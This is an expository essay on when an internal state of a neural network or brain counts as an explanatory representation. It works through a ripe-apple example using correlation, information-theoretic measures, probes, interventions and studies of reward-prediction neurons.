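# When an internal representation in a neural model counts as an explanation

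## What it means to call an internal representation explainable

A representation stands for something else, as a map stands for a city. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers explain behaviour by appealing to representations inside a brain or a machine. They might say, for example, that a rat finds its way through a maze because cells in its brain represent where it is, or that an image classifier labels a photograph "dog" because something inside it represents snouts and fur. Yet there is little agreement about what "representation" means. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, a preface to a collection of papers on the question, attribute part of the disagreement to the use of everyday examples. People have agreed on what the marks on a map mean, but no such agreement determines what a neuron's activity means, so assumptions that suit maps, diagrams and written words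 may not hold for brains or computers.

An artificial neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum to get its activation. A unit with a high activation is said to "fire", a term from neuroscience. The first layer takes in the input, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the middle layers pass activations forward, and the last layer gives the output, such as a label or an action. During training, an algorithm changes the weights in small steps so that the network makes fewer errors or earns more reward. Usually nobody decides in advance what a unit in the middle layers is for, so researchers have to find out by measurement.

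The measurement may concern one unit, a pattern over many units, or a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the units' activations. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, call all of these "internal states", a neutral term that leaves open whether they are representations.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. An agent sees 100 apples, one at a time. Half are ripe, and colour is a good but imperfect guide to ripeness.

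| | Red | Not red |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe | 45 | 5 |
| Unripe | 5 | 45 |

Two units in the agent's network, A and B, fire exactly when the apple in view is red. B is connected to the output that controls eating, so the agent eats when B fires and moves on when it doesn't. Eating a ripe apple gives the agent reward. A has no outgoing connections, so its activation doesn't affect the rest of the network. Logs of A's and B's activity over the 100 apples would be identical.

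Most people will say that unit B explains what the agent does. That is a reasonable answer, but explaining why it is right takes some work, and much of the evidence that researchers collect about real networks would fit unit A just as well.

### Three claims in one word

Calling an internal state "explainable" can mean any of three things. One is that the state has an explanation, so somebody can say what drives it. For unit A, that explanation would run from the pixels through the earlier layers to the colour of the apple. Sometimes the ability to represent something is itself what needs explaining. Baker and colleagues point out that saying a person can represent the meaning of "unicorn" may only describe a capacity, without identifying what inside the person accounts for it.

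They may instead mean that the state explains something else, usually behaviour. People mean this when they pick B over A, and it is the main subject here.

Calling an internal representation explainable may also mean that people can understand it. *Mapping Knowledge Representations to Concepts* (Holmberg, Davidsson and Linde, 2023) reviews nine papers that try to match the internal states of networks to concepts humans already have. Six of them mention concept activation vectors, a technique that looks for a direction in a layer that corresponds to a concept such as "striped". The reviewers found the goal of this literature ambiguous, though nine papers is a small sample. Some of the work aims to understand the model, and some aims to give users explanations they can act on. One medical paper compared a network's concepts with those dermatologists routinely use, and a central aim of the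 medical work in general was to build trust in the model's decisions. The review starts from a definition of explanation in which someone explains something to someone, so success depends partly on the listener.

Two of these claims hold for Unit A, since anyone can trace what makes it fire and understand the description "fires for red", but it has no effect on the model's output. A pattern over thousands of units might equally control an output without matching any concept that has a name. So showing that people can understand a state is not, by itself, evidence that the state explains behaviour.

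### Vehicle, content and explanandum

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing, such as the ink on a map or the activation of a unit, and the content is what it stands for. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's essay for researchers who study the insides of AI models, applies this distinction to their common term "feature". In a 2020 paper on the circuits inside image classifiers, Olah and colleagues wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of vehicles. They also wrote of neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", where "features" refers to content. The essay recommends asking separately what the model represents and which part of the network represents it.

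The vehicle is easy to identify for unit B, since it is B's activation, but the content is harder to identify. B fires for red apples and most red apples are ripe, so B might stand for redness, for ripeness, or for something like "worth eating". Examining the unit more closely will not settle which. One reader of the essay commented that "feature" is also ambiguous, because it can mean something researchers find by its statistical properties or something they find by its effect on the whole computation. A is a feature only in the statistical sense, while B is a feature in both.

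It also matters what an explanation is supposed to explain, which is called the explanandum. We might ask why an agent ate this apple, why most of the apples it eats are ripe, or why it sometimes eats an unripe one. B's firing bears directly on why the agent ate this apple, but it cannot explain why most of the apples it eats are ripe without the further fact that red apples tend to be ripe. Two researchers who disagree about whether B "explains the behaviour" may have different explananda in mind.

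### Prediction without explanation

The word "explanandum" comes from *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948), which shaped most later work on explanation. The paper sets out what philosophers call the covering-law account, on which to explain an event is to deduce it from a set of true statements. The set must include at least one general law that the deduction needs, and the set as a whole must be testable by experiment or observation.

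One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column first drops and then climbs. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands more than the glass does. The drop and the rise both follow from the laws of thermal expansion and the facts about the thermometer. They concluded that explanation and prediction share one logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened when someone produces the argument.

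If they are right, unit A explains eating. "Whenever A fires, the agent eats" holds without exception in this agent, and together with the fact that A has just fired, it implies that the agent eats. A defender could object that this regularity is not a law of nature, but philosophers have never agreed on what separates laws from regularities that merely happen to hold, and Hempel himself admitted that he had not solved the problem.

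The best-known case against the account is a flagpole. The philosopher Woodward, in *Explanation*, credits it to Bromberger (1966). Take a pole of height *h* and a sun at angle *θ* above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, the length of the shadow is

*s* = *h* / tan *θ*.

When the sun is at 45 degrees, we can deduce that a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow, and this deduction seems to explain the shadow well. The same law also gives *h* = *s* tan *θ*, so anyone who measures the shadow can deduce the height of the pole. This second deduction meets every condition on the list, but it only lets us predict the height, since the shadow's length is not why the pole is ten metres tall.

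The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* adds a case from Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so Jones will not become pregnant. The argument is sound, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones will not become pregnant. Salmon held that the deductions in both cases fail to explain because they don't cite causes.

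Another of Salmon's examples is closer to unit A. Falling air pressure causes a storm and moves a barometer's needle, so the needle predicts the storm without helping to cause it. Similarly, the apple's colour makes A fire and, through B, makes the agent eat. Salmon hoped for a time that probabilities could identify the cause in such cases, because once the pressure is known, the barometer reading doesn't improve the forecast. But Woodward notes that the same probabilities would hold if the barometer changed the pressure and the pressure caused the storm. A and B are even harder to tell apart because they always fire for the same apples, so no statistic from the log could show which one makes the agent eat.

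### What would change

Woodward's own answer, given in a simple form in *Flagpoles anyone?* (Woodward, 2022), is that X causes Y if it is possible to intervene on X and Y would change under some such intervention. An intervention here is a manipulation that changes Y, if at all, only through X. Shortening a flagpole shortens its shadow, but changing the shadow by putting up a barrier that keeps sunlight off the pole leaves the pole's height the same. This is why the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the reverse.

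On this view, an explanation shows how the thing being explained would have been different if other things had been different. It does not need a law of nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a spring, whose pull grows in proportion to how far it is stretched, until it breaks. This rule explains the pull even though it holds only within a certain range. The view suits neural networks, because nobody has laws for them and the link between a unit and an output may hold only for some activations. It also distinguishes unit B from unit A. With a red apple in view, the agent still eats if we silence A but passes the apple by if we silence B, so on this view B helps explain the eating and A does not.

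Woodward concedes that "intervention" is a causal notion, so his answer will not fully satisfy someone who is puzzled about where causal direction comes from. He looks for a basis for direction in facts about the world, including the fact that causally independent variables tend to be statistically independent. Elliott and Lange (2022), in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, doubt that direction rests on any such fact. Suppose someone blew up flagpoles over the course of a day and, by coincidence, the height of the poles that observers measured came to vary with the angle of the sun. The two variables would no longer be statistically independent, but poles would still cast shadows exactly as before. This is a serious dispute about what causation is, but it does little to undermine the use of interventions on an artificial network, where a researcher can set any activation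 to any value and watch the output.

Another objection is that if explanations are better the more what-if questions they answer, then a full list of the network's weights should be a better explanation than any remark about unit B. The encyclopedia credits the general form of this objection to Franklin-Hall and Weslake. It challenges the view that describing representations adds something to a description of the machinery.

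Interventions show that B causes eating, but they do not by themselves show that it does so by representing anything. A faulty connection that set off eating at random would pass the same test. Sprevak and Fallon report a similar argument from Krakauer and Ramsey, who hold that calling a brain state a "causal mediator" often explains and predicts as much as calling it a representation. Some philosophers therefore add further requirements, for example that the state can be wrong, or that it belongs to a mechanism whose parts together produce the behaviour.

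### Four aspects and three levels

Baker and colleagues sort the existing definitions by how much each emphasizes four aspects of an internal state, but they decline to pick a single definition.

The least demanding aspect of representation is information, which means that the state depends statistically on some feature of the world. The next is usefulness, which means that the information matters to the system's goals. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat trying to solve the maze, but becomes useful if the rat looks for a place to climb out. The third is usable format. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but the brain needs many further steps to extract it. Researchers usually count information as usable when it is linearly decodable, meaning that a weighted sum of activations can recover it. A state can have either usefulness or usable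 format without the other. Wall texture, for example, might be easy to decode and still be useless to the rat. The last aspect is actual use, which means that the state has a causal effect on what happens downstream.

From these aspects the paper builds three levels of thinking about representation.

- **Level 1, information.** Any state that carries information about something represents it. A person's heart rate represents their excitement.
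- **Level 2, usable.** The information must be useful for a goal, in a usable format, or both. The typical test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off the internal states.
- **Level 3, used.** The state must make a causal difference downstream.

Work on the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, shows the step from Level 2 to Level 3. Researchers can decode from its activity whether a person is looking at a face, which makes it a candidate for explaining how people recognise faces. Baker and colleagues call that a "how possibly" explanation. A "how actually" explanation needs evidence that the brain uses this information. Some evidence comes from electrical stimulation of the area, which produces face-like perceptions, and from damage to it, which impairs face recognition while sparing other visual abilities.

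On the paper's account, the levels are not a ranking with Level 3 at the top, and the later levels are not simply subsets of the earlier ones. Each has a use that the others do not. Someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by sound alone has stored information that hardly affects their behaviour yet but will matter once they learn the language. Level 3 excludes this information. An engineer who wants to reuse a trained network for a new task has little reason to care whether the network used the information for the old task. Unit A is as good as unit B for that engineer, because a new connection could put A's information to use.

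So A and B both represent redness at Level 1, but only B does at Level 3. Level 2 is less clear. A's activation is easy to decode, which is enough to pass the usual test. But Baker and colleagues also describe a stricter notion of usability, which requires a state to be available to the parts of the system that would use it, and A isn't available to any of them.

At a 2024 neuroscience conference, the group asked visitors to their poster at which level they thought about representations and at which level they published. Some thought at a higher level than they published, and none did the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but the pattern is plausible. For example, a researcher who is convinced that a unit drives eating, but has shown only that it fires for red apples, is thinking at a higher level than they can publish.

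## The view that correlation with inputs or rewards is enough

The least demanding view of representation is that an internal state represents whatever it reliably varies with. On this view, which is Level 1 of the three levels described earlier, units A and B both represent redness.

Few philosophers would defend the view in this bare form, but much research proceeds as though it were true, for understandable reasons. Anyone who can record a state and the thing it might stand for can measure a correlation, without knowing how the rest of the system works. A correlation also connects the state to something in the world, which accounts of representation usually have to do. And for a long time neuroscientists had little other evidence. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, traces the field's early concept of representation to equipment that let researchers record neural activity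 but rarely produce it.

In a typical experiment, a researcher varies one property of a stimulus and plots a neuron's average firing rate against it to get the neuron's tuning curve. In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel found that neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, are tuned to the orientation of what an animal sees. Place cells, in the hippocampus, are tuned to where the animal is. *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021) says that this approach might be called "the dominant paradigm" and that it won a Nobel Prize as recently as 2014. The approach is even easier to apply to artificial networks, where a researcher can record every unit on every input.

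### What neuroscientists accept as evidence

*Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* (Vilarroya, 2017) reports an email survey of 266 researchers who had used the word "representation" in their papers. About half worked on place cells. The rest used multivariate pattern analysis, in which an algorithm learns to tell from brain scans what a person is seeing or doing. Vilarroya asked them how they intuitively define representation and whether and how it can be measured, and received 102 replies.

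All but one of the respondents thought that a neural representation needs both something neural and something in the environment. They differed on how the two are related. Some wrote that neurons point to a feature, and others that neurons carry information about it, encode it or resemble it as a map does. Vilarroya suggests, as common ground, that a representation is a pattern of activity that "stands for some environmental feature in the internal workings of the brain". The respondents accepted almost any statistical measure of the correlation, as long as the correlation was reliable, meaning that it recurs when researchers repeat the measurement and holds for different examples of the same feature.

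This is weaker support for the correlational view than it may seem. The email listed "mutual information" and "reliable correlations" as examples of possible measures, which may have prompted the answers. Besides, a neuroscientist can use correlation to detect representations without thinking that they are correlations, just as a doctor can use a thermometer to detect an infection without thinking that an infection is a high temperature. Unit A fits one respondent's warning that some so-called representations will be "merely epiphenomenal", informing the experimenter but having no direct relationship to how the brain operates.

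### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

The usual correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relationships. If a unit fires for very small apples and very large ones but not for those in between, the coefficient can be zero even though the unit's activity clearly depends on size. Information theory has a more general measure, which starts from entropy. The entropy of a variable *x* is

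H(*x*) = −Σ p(*x*ᵢ) log₂ p(*x*ᵢ),

where the sum runs over the possible values of *x*. It measures, in bits, how uncertain we are about *x*. If an apple is equally likely to be ripe or unripe, the entropy is 1 bit, and if we already know that it is ripe, the entropy is 0. The mutual information between *x* and *y* is the amount by which learning *y* reduces our uncertainty about *x*, on average:

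I(*x*; *y*) = H(*x*) − H(*x*|*y*).

Here H(*x*|*y*) is the uncertainty about *x* that remains once we know *y*.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, use these quantities to state precisely what neuroscientists look for as evidence of representation. They write *s* for the feature of interest, *r* for the neural response and *n* for some other feature. Three of their four requirements concern how the response relates to the world. The fourth, functionality, requires that the rest of the brain use the response.

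Sensitivity is I(*s*; *r*)/H(*s*), the share of our uncertainty about the feature *s* that the response *r* removes. A state can represent a feature without being perfectly sensitive to it. For example, someone who can hardly tell one tree from another may have a state that represents beeches, even though it often occurs in front of other trees. Beeches may still be what the state is most sensitive to.

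Specificity is I(*s*; *r*)/H(*r*), the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for. A neuron that responds to both faces and the animal's alertness has lower specificity for faces than one that responds only to faces.

Invariance to another feature is

1 − I(*n*; *r*|*s*)/H(*r*|*s*).

The fraction is the share of the response's remaining variability that *n* accounts for once we know *s*. A neuron that responds to a face the same way in any lighting is invariant to lighting. All three measures run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity and specificity here differ from the quantities of the same names that doctors use for diagnostic tests.

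Sensitivity by itself would be a poor criterion. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so the eye is at least as sensitive to faces as any brain area that gets its information from the eye. Likewise, the pixels of a photograph are at least as sensitive to the presence of a dog as any unit in an image classifier. Specificity and invariance, as Pohl and colleagues point out, tend to increase from one stage to the next, and they are better reasons for saying that a late area represents faces and the eye does not.

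Pohl and colleagues also use apples as their example, and their measures are easy to work out for the 100 apples described earlier. Units A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with ripeness. Before we look at either unit, our uncertainty about whether an apple is ripe is 1 bit. An apple has a 90% chance of being ripe if the unit fires and a 10% chance if it doesn't. In both cases 0.469 bits of uncertainty remain, so each unit carries 0.531 bits of information about ripeness. Each unit fires for half of the apples, so H(*r*) is also 1 bit, and both sensitivity and specificity are 0.531.

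This apparent evidence that the units represent ripeness disappears when we take colour into account. An apple's colour determines whether the units fire, so once we know its colour, their firing adds no information about its ripeness. Their invariance to colour is 1 − 0.469/0.469 = 0, because colour removes all the uncertainty about their firing that remains once we know ripeness. Their sensitivity and specificity for redness are both 1.

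So correlation can do more than its critics sometimes allow. Here it shows that the units track colour and not ripeness, but only because somebody recorded the colour. Pohl and colleagues stress that leaving out a relevant feature can lead researchers to name the wrong one, and they suggest including apples that stay green when ripe. The three measures, like any other statistic from the log, also cannot distinguish A from B.

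Neuroscientists rarely calculate these quantities, because most data sets are too small. Instead, they estimate sensitivity from how well a decoding model, such as a probe, predicts the feature from the response. This gives only a lower bound, since a poor decoder misses information in the response. A researcher may therefore wrongly conclude that a neuron is more sensitive to one feature than to another because the decoder was worse at extracting the second.

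### Reward and prediction error

Rewards need separate treatment because, unlike an apple's colour, they come after a unit fires and depend on what the agent does. Researchers are also often more interested in the reward an agent expects than in the reward it gets, and nobody can observe the expected reward directly.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, the value V(*s*) of a situation *s* is the total reward that the system can expect from there on. (The letters *s* and *r* have different meanings here than in the formulas above.) Suppose the system moves from *s* to a new situation *s*′ and receives a reward *r* on the way. The reward prediction error is

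δ = *r* + γV(*s*′) − V(*s*),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A positive δ means that things have turned out better than expected, and the system raises its estimate of V(*s*). A negative δ means that they have turned out worse, and it lowers the estimate.

For the apple-eating agent, we can treat each apple as a separate episode, set γ to 1 and count eating a ripe apple as a reward of 1. Of the 100 apples, 45 end in a reward, so the expected reward before an apple comes into view is 0.45. Seeing a red apple raises this to 0.9, which gives δ = 0 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45. If the apple turns out to be ripe, there is a further error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If it turns out to be unripe, the error is −0.9.

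Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected such errors to recordings of certain neurons in the monkey midbrain. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical that affects many other parts of the brain. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a recent paper on behavioural therapy, they fire more than usual when a reward is better than expected, do not change when it is fully predicted, and fire less than usual when an expected reward does not arrive. A follow-up, *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998), also describes stronger responses to unpredicted rewards than to predicted ones. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, rank the hypothesis that dopamine neurons signal these errors among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though "not without controversy".

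This is about as strong as correlational evidence gets. Many neurons might fire when an animal gets a reward, but far fewer would also match, by accident, the formula's predictions of when the response should vanish and when it should reverse.

Still, δ depends on V, so researchers have to assume something about what the animal expects before they can correlate anything with δ. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* fitted many models to the behavior of mice choosing between two options whose hidden state switched at random. Models in which the mouse updates its beliefs about the hidden state by Bayes' rule matched the dopamine measurements better than models without such beliefs. The comparisons used the same neurons and differed only in the calculated prediction error.

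### Reward neurons in language models

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for counterparts of these signals in language models. They gave the models problems, mostly in mathematics, and defined the value of a partly written answer as the probability that the model would go on to answer correctly. They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict this value from the activations in one layer. Then they removed more and more of the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe did about as well with fewer than 1% of the inputs as with all of them. Xu and colleagues call the remaining units "value neurons".

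They score the probe by the chance that it gives a higher value to a question the model will answer correctly than to one it will get wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. Before the model wrote anything, the value neurons scored 0.67 on average over four models and two sets of questions. An existing linear probe that uses the whole layer scored 0.60. But question length alone scored 0.62, and for one of the four models it scored higher than the value neurons on both sets. Longer questions are presumably harder, so the neurons may partly track length. Comparing the two scores does not show how much the neurons still predict among questions of the same length. A conditional measure like Pohl and colleagues' would test that.

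To find "dopamine neurons", Xu and colleagues split answers into paragraphs, had the model finish the answer several times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it was right. They used the change in this success rate from one paragraph to the next as the prediction error and trained a second probe to predict it. Again a small fraction of the probe's inputs was enough, though they kept only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, which excludes the less clear cases. They show one unit whose activation peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a logical mistake.

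They also intervened on a model with 7 billion parameters, setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero and then testing the model on a standard set of maths problems.

| Units set to zero | Average accuracy over four layers |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random units | 74.6% |
| Units chosen by a probe for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Units with the largest weights | 71.6% |
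| Units chosen by Wanda, a method for pruning networks | 65.8% |

Removing the value neurons in layer 5 reduced accuracy the most, to 1.2%. Removing those in layer 2 also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 percentage points, but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points.

So these units, unlike unit A, affect what the model does, but perhaps not because they carry value. Units needed for arithmetic would also be needed to solve maths problems, and they might well correlate with success. Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and mention that the selected units may overlap with those that have unusually large activations. Zeroing such units could disrupt a layer whatever they represent. The tests of factual recall are only limited evidence against this kind of general damage, because an error has more chances to do harm in a long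 chain of reasoning than in a short answer.

Correlation is enough for some purposes. Xu and colleagues had three models write four candidate continuations at the end of each paragraph and used the dopamine probe to pick the best. Average accuracy on the maths problems was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for picking at random. The method works whether or not the models use the information.

### Neurons that follow the price of Bitcoin

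A correlation with reward can also be an accident of statistics. The best-studied case concerns action values. Suppose a rat chooses again and again between two actions that pay off with different probabilities. A popular theory is that it keeps an estimate Q of the reward each action brings. After it takes action *i* and gets a reward *R*, the estimate changes to

Qᵢ + α(*R* − Qᵢ),

where α is the learning rate, and the estimate for the other action stays the same. Researchers fit this model to the rat's choices, calculate both values for every trial and test whether a neuron's firing correlates with them. If it correlates significantly with exactly one of the two, they count it as an action-value neuron. Several prominent studies found that 10–40% of the neurons they recorded in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that is involved in choosing actions, met this test.

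Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested the method on simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly and had no connection to the task. It classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, although slightly less than 10% were expected by chance. It identified the same proportion, 42%, of simulated neurons that did encode action values.

The test goes wrong because it assumes that trials are independent. A drifting neuron fires at nearly the same rate from one trial to the next, and learned values also change slowly. Hundreds of trials therefore amount to far fewer independent observations, and two slow curves will often rise or fall together by chance. Collecting more trials does not help and can make things worse, because the correlation needed for significance shrinks as the number of trials grows. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein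 found the same problem in real neurons when they compared recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats with action values from unrelated simulations. The method classified 36% and 23% of the neurons, respectively, as "action-value neurons".

Meijer (2021), in *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, made the same point on a larger scale. Of 40,010 neurons recorded in 58 mice, about 70% correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording, and 35% still did after a standard correction for running many tests.

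Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein propose one way to avoid the error, which is to compare each neuron with the action values from its own session and from other sessions, and count it only if the match with its own session is unusually strong. In simulations, this test detected drifting neurons no more often than chance and still found 29% of the real action-value neurons. When they applied it to published recordings from the rat nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%. A similar procedure reduced the share of Meijer's cryptocurrency neurons to 5.6%, close to the 5% expected by chance.

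They also propose changing the experiment so that the experimenter mixes four clearly marked contexts at random instead of keeping the reward probabilities constant over long blocks. Once the animal has learned, the experimenter compares firing with the true probabilities. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives the general principle. If the experimenter sets a variable by a random rule, the same rule can generate any number of imaginary sessions. A real correlation between the neuron's activity and the variable should stand out from the correlations between that activity and the imaginary sessions.

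Some of the researchers whose findings were in doubt replied with new analyses of their own data. In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) applied four tests that allow for drift to recordings from eight areas of the rat brain. With three tests, action-value neurons were more common than chance in every area except one part of the striatum. With the fourth, which compares sessions, they were more common than chance in only some areas, including the striatum. Shin and colleagues argue that this test may be too strict for their experiments, because all of their sessions used the same four pairs of reward probabilities in similar blocks. The values from one session therefore resembled those from another, and a genuine action-value neuron's activity would correlate with both.

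That criticism seems fair, and it makes the 3.6% less conclusive than it first appears. But the standard method still inflated the original counts. A trained network with fixed weights does not drift in this way from one separate input to the next, but the problem can return when researchers track a unit and the reward over the course of training, or over the successive steps of one long answer.

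### Action and salience

A real correlation with reward may be due to something else that accompanies reward. In the apple example, both units have a correlation of about 0.90 with the agent's reward, which is higher than their correlation with ripeness. The agent gets a reward only if it eats, and it eats exactly when the units fire. The units fire for all 50 apples it eats, ripe or not, so once we know that the agent ate, they carry no information about the reward. Their correlation with reward comes from their correlation with eating, which unit A has even though it does nothing.

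Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found the same confusion in research on action values. They simulated a learner that has no action values and simply adjusts its probability of choosing action 1 after each reward or failure. They then simulated neurons whose firing follows this probability. The standard method classified 38% of them as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing action 1 tends to rise with the value of that action and fall with the value of the other, so these neurons should correlate with both. But firing is noisy, and often only one of the correlations reaches significance. Adding the actual choices to the analysis only reduced the share to 36%.

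Their remedy is to test whether a neuron correlates with both the sum and the difference of the two action values, Q₁ and Q₂. If the values vary equally, the sum and the difference are uncorrelated. A neuron that follows the probability of choice should then correlate only with the difference, while one that follows a single action value should correlate with both. In an experiment with randomly mixed contexts, this test identified 32% of the simulated action-value neurons and wrongly included 5% of the simulated choice neurons.

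Shin and colleagues examined real neurons and found that, depending on the brain area, 26–63% of those that responded to an action value also followed the sum of the two action values, and 13–43% followed the difference. A neuron may follow any combination *a*Q₁ + *b*Q₂, and better statistics cannot determine which combinations count as representing an action value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein point out that researchers have to decide this before they can test for such a representation.

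Salience is a further confound. Most rewards are salient, meaning that they stand out and attract attention, but so are loud noises and painful shocks. The abstract of *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* describes dopamine neurons as apparently signalling errors in predicting "salient and rewarding events", which leaves open how much each of the two contributes. One way to separate them is to compare rewards with equally salient unpleasant events, because a signal of value should move in opposite directions for the two, while a signal of salience should move in the same direction. Reward may not even be necessary. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* concludes from its experiments that dopamine is critical to learning about events that carry no reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* also mentions single-neuron recordings which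 suggest that part of the dopamine signal reflects the ongoing regulation of behaviour, so the signal may not be purely for learning.

Soma, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with such confounds in *Hierarchical Distribution of Reward Representation in the Cortical and Hippocampal Regions*. Rats released one of two pedals and received a drop of sweetened water if they chose the correct one. A classifier could tell rewarded from unrewarded trials from the activity of neurons in each of six brain regions. It did best with the hippocampus and worst with the motor areas, which Soma and colleagues call a hierarchy of reward representation. But the unrewarded trials ended with an error sound. A neuron that responded to the sound, or to the movements of drinking, would help the classifier as much as one that responded to the reward, so its accuracy alone cannot show which of these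 the regions represent.

### One state, many correlates

A careful experimenter can remove some of these confounds. But critics of the correlational view think the confounds point to a deeper problem, which is that every state correlates with many things and cannot plausibly represent them all. Units A and B, for example, already have many correlates.

| What varies from apple to apple | Correlation with A and with B |
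|---|---|
| Colour | 1.00 |
| Whether the agent eats | 1.00 |
| Expected reward once the apple is in view | 1.00 |
| Prediction error when the apple comes into view | 1.00 |
| Reward received | 0.90 |
| Ripeness | 0.80 |

New experiments could shorten the list. For example, if red apples suddenly stopped bringing rewards, the expected reward would change, but the units would keep firing for red, at least at first. But there will always be other candidates. Vilarroya imagines a scientist who finds neural activity that correlates only with things that weigh less than 125 grams. Unless that category matters to the animal, it would be odd to say that the animal represents it, however strong the correlation.

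We also can't simply choose the strongest correlate, because it may not be what the neural activity represents. Many animals flee from a dark shape that quickly grows larger in their field of view. The neural activity behind this response may correlate very closely with growing dark shapes and much less closely with danger, because animals lose little by fleeing from something harmless but can die if they fail to flee from a predator. Yet, as Baker, Lansdell and Kording observe, researchers widely assume that such animals represent something dangerous, since danger makes fleeing worthwhile.

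Correlation is also symmetric. The mutual information I(*x*; *y*) always equals I(*y*; *x*), so if carrying information about something were enough to represent it, the redness of an apple would represent the firing of unit A just as much as the firing represents the redness. A defender can add that only internal states count, and only when the thing they stand for causes them. That removes the absurd cases, but it also rules out states that represent what is about to happen, such as an expected reward. It also doesn't settle which cause is represented, because the apple's skin, the light it reflects and the pixels in the agent's camera all help to cause the firing.

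*Do Retinal Neurons Also Represent Somatosensory Inputs?* (2023) extends the criticism to prediction in general. According to the paper, judging hypotheses about what neurons represent only by how well they explain or predict the data can lead to absurd conclusions, and researchers must also consider what the neurons are for.

The usual reply is that correlation was only meant as a first step. Baker, Lansdell and Kording make it the first of four criteria and also require, among other things, that the state affect behaviour. Pohl and colleagues likewise present sensitivity, specificity and invariance as part of the evidence for a representation. On this view, correlation is a way to choose which states to test in harder experiments. Many researchers use it this way, which is sensible, but plenty of papers put "representation" in their titles after showing only a correlation.

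The shortlist can also leave things out. Two units may each be uncorrelated with ripeness and still determine it together, if apples are ripe exactly when one of the units fires and the other doesn't. Some groups of neurons track a feature only during tasks in which it matters, so an experiment with the wrong task will miss them. Pohl and colleagues restrict their measures to states that carry information about the world, and set aside imagination, hypothetical reasoning and goals. Someone in an empty room who pictures an apple is representing an apple, but there is no apple there for the brain activity to correlate with. A defender can answer that the same activity correlates with real apples on other occasions, but it is harder to see how this answer would work for things that nobody has ever encountered.

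## The view that the information must be readable and used

Units A and B carry the same information about the apples, but only B affects whether the agent eats. Many researchers therefore require more than correlation before they call an internal state a representation. The rest of the system must be able to read the information and must also use it. Researchers test readability with probes, which leave the network unchanged, and test use with interventions, in which they change a state and observe the effect.

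### How a probe works

We can use a linear probe to test whether one layer of a language model carries information about parts of speech. We run the model on sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on, and record the layer's activations for each word as a list of numbers. The probe computes one weighted sum of these numbers for each label and converts the sums into probabilities. We train the probe's weights to give the correct labels higher probabilities, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. We then test the probe on sentences it wasn't trained on, because it could do well on its training sentences just by memorising them.

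Of the various kinds of probe, linear ones deserve particular attention because each unit in the next layer also starts by computing a weighted sum of the same activations. If a linear probe can recover a property, a single unit in the next layer could too, given suitable weights. Baker and colleagues add a practical reason to use linear probes, since complex ones can need prohibitive amounts of data.

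Information can be present without being readable in this sense. In the earlier example of two units that reveal ripeness only together, an apple is ripe exactly when one unit fires and the other doesn't. If each activation is either 0 or 1, a linear probe would need weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that are each above a threshold *t*, while 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ are both below it. This is impossible because *t* would have to be positive, and the sum of two weights above a positive *t* is also above *t*. A network with one more layer could compute the answer.

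The classic example from biology is the retina, whose signals carry information about which object is in view, but not in a form that a weighted sum can recover. Later stages of the visual system rearrange this information until a simple decoder can read it, and Baker and colleagues think this explains what those stages are for.

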